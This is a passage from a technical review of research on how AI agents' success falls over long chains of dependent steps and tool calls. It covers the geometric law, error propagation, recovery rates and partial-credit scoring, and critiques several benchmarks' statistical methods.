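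Self-conditioning cannot explain why so few runs are free of errors, though, because it begins only after the first mistake, when the run has already failed under an all-or-nothing rule. r^H depends on accuracy after a correct history, which was close to constant for the largest models. Self-conditioning matters more when an agent could still notice a mistake and undo it. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (an online shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a household game in text) resembled self-conditioning. They caution that such judgments are subjective.

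Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out their reasoning before answering, were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. The training may have made them less likely to imitate earlier turns. The experiment also deleted the reasoning from those turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. Nor did asking models to check their earlier totals, which used up the context window in some cases and led to new arithmetic mistakes in others.

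Sinha and colleagues tested the strongest models of 2025 by putting all the words into one message and searching for the longest list that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below gives the error rate per step that the geometric law would imply.

| Thinking model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
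| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which had to answer without reasoning, managed no more than six steps. The differences between thinking models are large, but each figure is based on only 20 to 50 lists. Sinha and colleagues point out that the steps are not strictly dependent, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups. They repeated the test with chains of matrix products, where the order matters, and again found that models had little success unless they reasoned first.

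### Nine models on four kinds of chain

Mittal (September 2026) set out to fit the geometric law to agents, using 10,664 runs by nine models. In three of the four task families, the model receives a stream of operations: updating account balances, following one variable through a series of reassignments, or applying edits to a short string. In the fourth, the agent uses a tool to follow a hidden chain of nodes and learns where to go next only by inspecting the current node. That makes the tool task the closest of the four to real agent work. The table shows how often each model reached the end of the chain.

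| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
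| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Seven of the nine models succeeded on every run at two steps (Mittal describes eight as "at or near ceiling"), and none succeeded on more than 33% of runs at sixteen. The decline is steep, but these models were small or dated by September 2026. Every percentage is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per cell. With so few runs, an observed 13% is compatible with a true rate between 4% and 38%. The small sample may be why Qwen2.5-7B appears to improve between four and sixteen steps.

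Mittal concludes that success follows a geometric law, because that curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The results on the tool task look more like a threshold. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over eight steps, so the law predicts 0.87², or 76%, over sixteen, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 67% of the time over eight steps and never over sixteen, where the law predicts 45%. Part of the fall may come from formatting. In 21% of all runs the model produced at least one reply that the program could not read as an action, and this happened more often on longer tasks.

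The study's projection to other benchmarks is inconsistent. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Success of 42% over eight steps requires a per-step reliability of about 0.90, and the 24% that Mittal projects for a hundred steps requires about 0.986, so no single value produces both. The figures could come from projecting success separately for each model and task and then averaging, since the few combinations with reliability near 1 would supply nearly all the successes at long lengths. If so, the average of 0.61 describes almost none of the tasks and is unsuitable for planning how long an agent can work.

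Mittal also reports that the risk of failure rises during a run, as average accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. A rising risk would contradict a law with constant r. But Mittal also says that models rarely recover from an error. If a wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy will fall during the run even if the risk of a first error stays constant. To show that the risk rises, accuracy at each step would have to be measured only on runs that were still correct up to that step.

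### What models of 2026 do on longer chains

Two benchmarks from 2026 give a clearer test because they report success on both single units and long chains. The predicted success rate below is the success rate on one unit raised to the power of the chain's length.

| Benchmark | Success on one unit | Length of the longest chains | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProgramDistill* | 83.4% | 8 | 23% | 23.1% |
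| *APIFlow-Bench* | 92.9% | 20 | 23% | 74.4% |

*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on restoring web applications, with tasks that required up to eight dependent repairs. The success rate closely matched the law's prediction, but this was partly a coincidence. Averaging over models and tasks of unequal difficulty should have put the actual rate above the prediction. It was no higher, which suggests that repairs in tasks with many dependent repairs were harder on average than the same number of separate repairs would have been.

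On *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan and colleagues found a far smaller loss than the law predicts, even with the suspect chains included (61% success), so multiplying success rates from separate tasks would have badly underestimated these agents. Failures on single subtasks may be concentrated in a few difficult ones. A chain also requires only one final answer in the correct form, whereas 20 single tasks require 20. On single tasks, 18 of the 19 models scored between 88% and 97%, and the margins of error on the long chains were too wide to rank the models there.

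Other results show steep declines but don't cleanly separate length from difficulty. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), 24 models working with live tool servers completed 39% of tasks that needed one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed more. When Wang and colleagues lengthened simulated physical tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, success fell over four lengths from 93% to 7% for GPT-5-mini and from 96% to 4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Huang and colleagues found that depth, the number of turns that have to happen in sequence, moderately predicted difficulty among tasks with similar amounts of work. On two sets of human-curated tasks, the rank correlation between depth and other models' pass rates was −0.31. Once depth was known, the number of turns a model took did not improve the prediction.

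Step limits can also make measured success decline as tasks grow longer. On the hard web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200, and its success rate was still rising at 200. A researcher who stopped the runs at 100 steps would have recorded many unfinished ones as failures on long tasks. The result shows that an agent can remain productive well past its hundredth action. It is compatible with the geometric law, which concerns the steps a task requires, not the steps an agent takes.

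### The number of steps or the length of the text

A longer chain usually leaves more text for the model to read, so either the number of steps or the amount of text could cause the decline. Mittal attributes it to the number of steps, but in the comparison described earlier, where success fell faster with a shortened history, shortening the history also removed the model's earlier reasoning. When the model received all the operations in one message, success started lower but fell at about the same rate as with one operation per turn (0.40 against 0.44 in log-odds per doubling).

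That is not conclusive either, because more operations also made the single message longer. Mittal made both comparisons only on the three streaming families, so they provide no direct evidence about the tool task, where the decline was worst.

Whether a shorter history helps seems to depend on what it leaves out. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma3 12B kept its running total correct for longer. Each new total depends only on the previous one, so the deleted turns contained nothing useful and may have contained errors to imitate. In software work, by contrast, *ContextWeaver* (2026), a method for choosing which earlier results a coding agent keeps in full, often kept results that a window of the last six steps would have dropped. Choosing results by their relation to the current step worked better than keeping the latest ones, and the method cut repeated file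 reads by about half.

Added text also seems to reduce success when the number of steps stays the same. Zhao's experiments with longer lists suggest this, and Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much larger losses in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*. They split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, the second of which relied on something from the first. For example, an agent might find hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts, extending the history to as many as 150,000 tokens. Success on the second part fell from 46.2% to 21.2% for o4-mini and from 44.4% to 2.7% for GPT-4.1.

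Besides adding length, the inserted records left the agent on the website of the last unrelated task, and it had to work out which earlier task the instruction referred to. Without them, it was already in the right place. Agents often continued the most recent inserted task, and GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72% of runs. Success also dropped sharply as soon as any records were inserted. Chung and colleagues therefore show that a history full of other work can severely reduce an agent's performance, but they do not isolate the effect of length. A fairer control would insert the same amount of text without competing tasks and leave the agent on the right page.

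*LOCA-bench* (2026) tested newer models on environments with descriptions of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Accuracy fell quickly for most models as the descriptions grew. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96% at the shortest length, while GPT-5.2 declined less and remained relatively accurate at the longest. Here too, larger environments at first required more tool calls, so steps and text increased together. *ProgramDistill* suggests that success falls with more repairs even when prompt length changes little. The median prompt grew from 47,500 tokens for one repair to 107,500 for eight. Most of that growth came within the first four repairs, but success kept falling after that. Success also fell with more repairs among runs with similar prompt sizes. Because prompt size depends partly on how a run goes, this comparison is a useful check but not an experiment.

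Small amounts of text can matter more than large ones if they interrupt a pattern. When Serval inserted an irrelevant passage before each ledger entry, the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer, but the counter, which had never failed before, failed in all 20 runs. Additions were hardly affected. A shorter insertion, a list of the codes already seen, damaged the counter at least as much. In a follow-up with the irrelevant passages, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the exact count preceded each message. These results come from one small model without thinking, but they show why the total number of tokens is a poor description of how a long task affects an agent.

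Mittal's claim that steps and not context drive the decline is unproven and probably too simple. Success falls as the number of dependent steps grows, even when prompts are similar in size. Irrelevant or competing text also lowers success when tasks have similar numbers of steps. Current experiments cannot show how much each contributes in ordinary agent work.

### A million steps without an error

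Giving each step its own short prompt keeps the context short even when the chain is long. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built on this idea that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils it. In earlier tests, where one model had to write out the whole solution, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost every time with more.

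MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats each call until one answer leads every other by k votes. It discards replies that are too long or incorrectly formatted, because these were wrong more often. Replies over about 700 tokens had an error rate near 10%, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

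If a single reply is correct with probability p, and all wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), the correct move wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect solution. For a model that gets one move in 500 wrong, the formula gives:

| Lead needed to win | Wrong moves after voting | Moves at even odds | Chance of solving 20 disks |
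|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 500 | 346 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 249,000 | 173,000 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 124 million | 86 million | 99% |

The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap model that does not reason before answering, and the system made every move correctly.

The geometric law still applies to MAKER. Its prompts do not grow as the task goes on, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, so r was close to constant. Voting raised r far above what one reply could achieve. Voting works only if repeated replies rarely share a mistake. In two test runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice, although one move in the full solution needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting helped much less when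 Sinha and colleagues tried it on Gemma3 12B. Every vote there came from the same growing conversation, which may have led the replies to repeat the same errors.

Long chains of steps therefore need not fail, but the puzzle is unusually well suited to small steps and voting. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, a few numbers describe the whole position, and identical answers are easy to count. An agent in the online shop could vote on its next tool call before making it, but someone would first have to divide the work into small steps and decide what information each step needs. Meyerson and colleagues leave that problem open. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most replies share, such as a misreading of an unclear refund policy.

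## How one wrong tool call affects later calls

An agent that makes a wrong tool call usually keeps working, and its later calls may rely on the wrong result. The damage depends mostly on whether the agent notices the mistake and can still undo it.

### Wrong tools, wrong arguments and silent errors

An agent can choose the wrong tool, or choose the right tool and give it wrong arguments. In either case, the tool may reject the call with an error message or run and return a normal-looking result. All four combinations can occur in the online shop.

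| | The tool rejects the call | The call runs silently |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent tries to cancel an order that has already arrived | The agent fetches today's catalogue price instead of the price paid |
| Wrong arguments | The agent leaves out the order number | The agent enters the number of a different order |

Suppose a customer paid in euros and wants a refund in pounds, less a 10% handling fee. The agent should look up order 5821 but types 5812, which also exists.

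| Call | Correct run | Run with the wrong order number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the price paid | €40 | €60 |
| 2. Convert it at £0.85 per euro | £34.00 | £51.00 |
| 3. Subtract the fee | £30.60 | £45.90 |
| 4. Issue the refund | £30.60 | £45.90 |

The agent made one mistake, in call 1, but every call differs from the correct run. Calls 2 to 4 are correct for the amount the agent had, and no tool reported an error.

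The measured share of each error type depends on which errors researchers count. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) traces visible errors back to their source and finds that an incorrect argument sometimes comes from an earlier wrong choice of tool. *ToolWeaver* (2026) counts only the first error in each run and checks the choice of tool before the arguments. Wrong tools made up 71% of errors in its simplest tasks and 95% in its hardest. Argument errors fell to about 5% in the hardest tasks, but only because the model rarely chose the right tool, so its arguments were rarely checked.

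Many wrong arguments start with a mistake in extracting a value from the user's request, not with an earlier call. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026), models made substantially more errors when extracting values from the request than when passing values from one call to the next. The mistyped order number is an extraction error, which then spreads through calls that handle their inputs correctly.

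### The same step after two different histories

A mistake late in a run may result from an earlier mistake or from the length of the history. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separate these causes in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* by scoring each step under two conditions. In the first, the history contains the correct calls and results for all earlier steps, and p is the share of steps the model gets right. In the second, the history contains what the model actually did, and g is the share it gets right. The loss from propagation is L = 1 − g/p, which is zero if the model is as accurate with its own history as with the correct one.

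The tasks are chains of calls to arithmetic tools. Each tool turns one number into another by a formula that the model can't see. The model has to pass the result to the next tool, and a rule about whether the number is even or odd determines which tool that is. A wrong tool still returns a number, so the error is silent, and the wrong number can change which tool should come next. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the most data:

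| Steps in the task | Tasks | p (correct history) | g (own history) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0% |
| 2 | 60 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 15% |
| 4 | 65 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 39% |
| 6 | 65 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 69% |
| 8 | 23 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 68% |

At six steps, the model's accuracy was 0.572 when it was given a correct history (p) and 0.179 when it wasn't (g), which is about 69% lower (g/p = 0.31). As tasks grew longer, accuracy fell much more slowly with a correct history, so the history's length explains only a small part of the decline.

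Noorain and colleagues tested four other open models on tasks of up to six steps. ALLaM 2 7B (225 tasks in total) had almost the same loss at six steps, 68%. The other three scored close to the maximum. Qwen3.6-27B (98 tasks) made no errors in 298 steps, the loss for gpt-oss-120b (108 tasks) was indistinguishable from zero, and Llama 3.3 70B (49 tasks) made a few errors.

The large losses therefore come from Llama 3.1 8B and ALLaM, two models that could barely do the task. The rule appears to determine which of two tools to call, so guessing would be right about half the time. Llama followed the rule only weakly, and ALLaM tended to choose the wrong tool. All 389 errors that models made after a correct history were wrong choices of tool, so the study provides little evidence about argument errors.

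The position of an error also affects L, because a mistake on the last step has no later steps to affect. On four-step tasks, six of the seven wrong steps by Llama 3.3 70B were last steps, so its errors seemed to have almost no effect on later steps. On six-step tasks its loss was 19%, with an 89% interval of 6% to 35%, though this comes from only 12 tasks. A researcher who compares models on short chains may conclude that a model is robust to its errors when those errors only came late.

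### What a fixed answer key cannot show

The main result of Noorain and colleagues concerns their scoring method, which compared each call with one correct sequence fixed in advance. Once a model has a wrong number, it can't return to that sequence, because the correct numbers depend on formulas it never sees. None of the 869 steps that models took after an error counted as correct. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have received the same scores as one that never did.

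Under such a rule, the loss L adds almost no information beyond the per-step accuracy p. A step counts only if the model got it and all earlier steps right, so the geometric law applies again. With a constant accuracy of 57.2% per step, that law alone gives an average of 21.5% over six steps, a loss of 62%. Most of the measured 69% loss therefore follows from the model getting 43% of steps wrong even with a correct history.

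Noorain and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how much an error reduces later accuracy, even though their scoring rule had already fixed the answer at 100%. The estimates were 92% for one AI model and 73% for the other, and the usual diagnostic checks found nothing wrong. A researcher could easily mistake such a number for a finding about the agent and publish it.

Noorain and colleagues argue that the problem generally affects benchmarks that compare an agent's calls with a fixed sequence. That may be too broad, and they acknowledge that their result may be specific to tasks with hidden formulas. In the refund example, the right order number is still in the customer's message, so the agent can look up the order again and get the correct amounts. Whether it gets credit depends on how the benchmark treats the extra call.

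The remedy is to count a call as correct if it continues correctly from the value the agent actually holds. Calls 2 to 4 of the wrong refund would then count as correct. When the stored replies were rescored this way, an earlier error reduced accuracy on later steps by 15% for Llama 3.1 8B (89% interval 2% to 27%) and by 32% for ALLaM (7% to 50%), instead of by 100%. After an error, both models mostly went on applying the task's rule about as well as before, but to the wrong numbers.

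The remaining reduction may reflect a model's tendency to make errors when its history contains its own earlier errors. Some of it could also come from task length, since most steps after an error belong to longer tasks, where Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate even with a correct history.

Under the new rule, calls no longer have a single right answer, so the scorer needs more code and results are harder to compare between systems. A high score also no longer means that the agent completed the task. In the refund example, the agent gets three calls out of four right but overpays by £15.30. The rule doesn't measure recovery either, because it rewards carrying on from a wrong value. An agent that went back to check the order after getting £51 might lose credit for departing from the expected continuation.

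### Checking only the final result

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) presents FuncBenchGen, a task generator. Its scoring checks only the final result, so an agent that goes wrong and corrects itself can still pass. Each task contains functions with random names, some of which need the outputs of others, and the model has to find one target value. The model sees a description of each function but has to infer the order of the calls. The experimenter sets the number of functions needed, the length of the longest chain of dependencies, and the number of irrelevant functions. A function that receives a wrong input returns a random wrong number without an error message.

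GPT-5, the best of seven models, found the target value in 72.5% of tasks that needed five functions, 38.2% of those that needed ten, and 15.0% of those that needed twenty. On tasks that needed ten functions, it succeeded almost 90% of the time when the last function depended directly on all the others, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain of dependent functions had four to eight links.

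Maekawa and colleagues also examined the logs, because the final value doesn't show how a run went wrong. About 80% of GPT-5's faulty calls used a value it had not yet obtained, and the other 20% used a wrong value. The model never called a nonexistent function or gave the wrong number of inputs. When every function also returned a list of all values found so far, GPT-5's success on five-function tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The list contained nothing new, so many of the failures probably came from losing track of known values.

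A check of the final state can also miss an error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call per run fail or return a plausible wrong value. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. Yet in 41% of cases, agents did not treat the wrong value as a problem. An agent that reads a wrong value may tell the customer something false without changing the database, which is one reason τ-bench also checks the agent's messages.

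### Newer models on larger graphs

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed 2026 results broken down by number of tool calls. It contains 270 puzzles modelled on escape rooms. Each puzzle is a graph of 5 to 25 tools and items, and the agent must work out which results to feed into which tools. The table shows how often people and three leading models of early 2026 solved the puzzles.

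| Nodes in the graph | Minimum calls, on average | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 98% | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| 10 | 18 | 95% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 15 | 28 | 85% | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| 20 | 37 | 82% | 71% | 53% | 60% |
| 25 | not reported | 80% | 60% | 43% | 13% |

The models performed similarly on the small graphs but differed widely on the largest, though the last row is based on only 30 puzzles. All three now have successors.

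In these puzzles, a wrong call returns an error message that identifies the wrong arguments, so agents are told about most of their errors. They still wasted many calls. On 20-node graphs, Opus 4.6 averaged 101 calls and GPT-5.4 averaged 214. Of Opus 4.6's calls to tools that needed earlier results, 17% came too early, and only 48% took their arguments from the right earlier results. Guo and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is passing results along the chain, not making single calls. That seems plausible, but an agent that gets stuck makes the same kind of bad call many times, so these percentages exaggerate how often its first attempt is wrong.

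Other results for recent models are less informative about how errors affect later calls. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, Claude Opus 5 passed tasks with longer reference solutions less often, but many failed runs hit a limit of 20 steps. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, GPT-5.6-Terra got 98% of 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls right. The functions in that test only return their own arguments, so the models had to work out the intermediate values themselves and never received a wrong result that could mislead them.

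### How often agents notice and repair errors

Agents repair many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors in runs by models that are now old, and the agents repaired 55% of the errors on desktop tasks and 33% of those on web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 46% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 66%. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, compared with 18% when they repaired only some and 21% when they repaired none, so partial repair seems to have little value.

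*LH-Bench* (2026) reports that coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired 70% of 590 errors. They repaired more than 85% when they received precise, compiler-style messages, but 17% when they received ambiguous signals about configuration. *PruneTIR* (2026) found that when models fix a wrong call, they usually do so within a few turns, and after that they tend to stay stuck.

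An agent may respond wrongly even when the error message is clear. After a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, it should usually repeat the call if doing so is safe. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call at most 37% of the time. Restating the error in a new user message, with a sentence of advice, raised success on tasks with explicit tool errors by 14 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 11 points for those with 32 to 70 billion.

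Silent errors are harder still. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, compared them with explicit failures at the same point in a task. They took recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows and chose 167 intermediate values that later steps needed. For each value, they gave the agent the same history with the correct value, a plausible wrong one or a visible failure, then let it continue freely. The agent could always recover by calling the original tool again, which would return the correct value.

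| | Success with the correct value | Success after a visible failure | Success after a silent error | Silent errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 51% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 53% | 36% | 28% |
| Range over ten models | 72–83% | 51–56% | 28–40% | 21–34% |

Kraishan reports that agents detected 91% of explicit errors and 59% of silent ones. The rate for silent errors is much higher than the one Zhang and colleagues found. But agents in Kraishan's study also reported problems in 27% of cases where nothing was wrong, and Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent also tried to fix it.

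Agents often failed even after noticing a silent error. They succeeded in 66% of the runs where they noticed the error and called the original tool again, and in 39% of those where they noticed it but did not call the tool again. Some agents obtained the correct value and then replaced it with their own assumption. *ParaRecover* (2026) similarly found that models were fairly good at locating errors but weaker at planning precise, efficient repairs.

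Telling agents to be more careful has helped little so far. Kraishan's instruction to check every result had no measurable effect on the two models tested. A more explicit check by Zhang and colleagues led three models to detect more errors and call the original tool more often, but their final success rose only modestly, and Opus 4.8's did not rise at all.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents were least likely to complete a task when the error came near the start of the workflow. They completed 31% of these tasks, compared with 40% when the error came late, even though they noticed early errors most often. An early wrong value can affect more of the later steps, as the mistyped order number did. The comparison is rough because only 13 of the 167 errors came late, and early and late errors involved different values.

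## How failures change on longer tasks

A failed run may be almost complete or may have achieved nothing. Suppose an agent in the online shop has to issue five refunds, and a run passes only if all five are right. The success rate counts each of the following as a failure, although a shop would handle each differently.

| What happens | What a researcher can measure |
|---|---|
| The agent issues four refunds correctly and gets the fifth wrong | The share of the task it completed (partial credit) |
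| The agent gets a different refund wrong each time it attempts the task | How much the result varies between runs |
| The agent jumps from order to order and never finishes | How disordered its tool calls are |

### Ten open models on tasks of four lengths

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) proposed a measure for each of these and applied them to 396 tasks. They sorted the tasks by estimated human time into four groups, each with 33 tasks in software engineering, 33 in web research and 33 in document processing. For example, a short software task is to fix a single wrong index, and a very long one is to port a program from Python 2 to Python 3. Ten open models attempted every task three times with a plain ReAct scaffold and three times with one that also let them keep notes, producing 23,392 runs.

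Khanal and colleagues define a "reliability decay curve" as the average pass^k of the tasks in each duration group. The curves and tables they publish, however, show the single-run success rate, so they say nothing about how often a model repeats its successes. These are the rates with the plain scaffold:

| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
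| MiniMax M2.5 | 95% | 93% | 84% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 95% | 82% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 94% | 84% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 91% | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84% | 62% | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77% | 48% | 22% | 31% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73% | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 41% | 39% | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 49% | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 11% | 4% | 6% |
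| Average | 76% | 60% | 51% | 53% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the geometric law predicts, but their data don't support this. They arbitrarily treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as one of up to 5 minutes, and so raise the short-task success rate to the fourth power. This predicts more successes than they observed for Qwen3 30B, but fewer for eight of the ten models.

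They also stress that model rankings change with task length. Qwen3 30B is slightly ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on the shortest tasks but 19 points behind on the longest. Most models keep roughly the same rank, though, and the rank correlation between the shortest and longest groups is about 0.92. The paper's most striking example is GLM-4.5 Air's fall from first place to fourth. That result comes from a different table, which seems to count only one result per task. In the rates above, GLM-4.5 Air is fourth in both groups.

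### How much failed runs complete

To give partial credit, Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six subtasks and assign them weights w that add up to 1. The score of a run is

G = Σ wᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed subtask i correctly and 0 otherwise. In a task about a slow database query, finding the cause is worth 0.25, writing a faster query 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that does only the first two gets 0.60. The weights are a matter of judgment, and a user may have no use for a correct diagnosis without a working repair.

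Averaged over all models, partial credit fell from 0.81 on the shortest tasks to 0.59 on the longest, but the size of the fall depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

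Part of the reason is that tasks that take people the same amount of time can require different numbers of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The times are estimates, which the researchers checked against their own working times on a sample of tasks.

On software tasks over 30 minutes, five models succeeded in 70% to 82% of runs, and the other five in at most 21%. Much of the steep decline in the software average therefore comes from the weaker five models.

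The published averages also show that the typical failed run was far from finished, whatever the task's length. A successful run scores 1, so if p is the success rate and G is the average partial credit across all runs, failed runs scored (G − p)/(1 − p) on average. This comes to about 0.24 for the shortest tasks, 0.15 and 0.20 for the middle groups, and 0.14 for the longest.

Many failed runs ended before the agent had completed a single subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, where 31% of its runs failed. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that one error makes further errors more likely, but the scaffold's limits could also explain it. The scaffold cut off any run that had used 120,000 input tokens, so an agent that had read a lot by then but written nothing would score zero.

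### Why the variance ratio adds little

Khanal and colleagues measured how duration affects variability by dividing the variance of success across tasks longer than 30 minutes by the variance across shorter tasks. They expected a high ratio to indicate instability, but the four strongest models had ratios of 2.4 to 2.6, while the other six had 1.3 or less. They concluded that a high ratio is a sign of capability, and recommended choosing models that have both a high ratio and high success on long tasks.

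A simpler explanation is that the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, whatever causes the failures. This is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Variance therefore rises when a model drops from 93% to 83%, which is closer to 50%, and falls when a model drops from 18% to 5%. The fourth column below is calculated from the two success rates alone.

| Model | Success up to 30 minutes | Success over 30 minutes | Ratio expected from these rates | Published ratio |
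|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The ratio therefore adds almost no information beyond the averages, and choosing a model by it would be a mistake. A model that succeeded 95% of the time at both lengths would have a ratio of 1, well below DeepSeek V3's, but would clearly be better.

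The ratio also doesn't measure how much runs of the same task differ, because it compares tasks. An agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks has a large variance across tasks and no variation between runs. Comparing pass^3 with single-run success in each duration group would measure variation between runs better. With only three runs per task, the result would be unreliable for any one task but still informative when averaged over the 99 tasks in a group.

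### Detecting disordered tool use

Khanal and colleagues use the word "meltdown" for the point at which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. Their detector looks at the agent's last five tool calls and computes the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that went to tool i. Entropy is zero if all five calls use the same tool, and 2.32 bits if they use five different ones. The detector flags a run at the first step where H is above 1.711 bits and also higher than it was five steps earlier.

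Two of the strongest models had the most flagged runs. The share of runs flagged rose from 4% on the shortest tasks to 19% on the longest for DeepSeek V3, and from 4% to 13% for MiniMax M2.5. No other model exceeded 4% at any length. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious strategies and sometimes become erratic, while weak ones follow simple routines and fail in an orderly way.

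The detector can't support this account. With five calls, entropy exceeds 1.711 bits only if the agent uses at least four different tools. An agent fixing a bug in an ordinary way might list a folder, read a file, rewrite it, run the tests and read another file, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. An agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of zero, so the detector misses the looping that its designers describe as typical of a meltdown. The scaffold also stopped any run that repeated an identical call three times within six steps, which prevented some of the worst loops from developing.

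Nobody has checked the flags against human judgment either. The paper describes a plan to tune the detector on 50 hand-labelled runs, but the thresholds came from an automatic calibration on 1,590 short runs, and the table meant to show the detector's accuracy is blank. Two models used a wider mix of tools on some long tasks, which may have been confusion or sensible exploration. On the longest tasks, Kimi K2.5 was about as successful as DeepSeek V3 but had far fewer flags, so high capability doesn't require such behaviour.

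### Notes and shorter pieces

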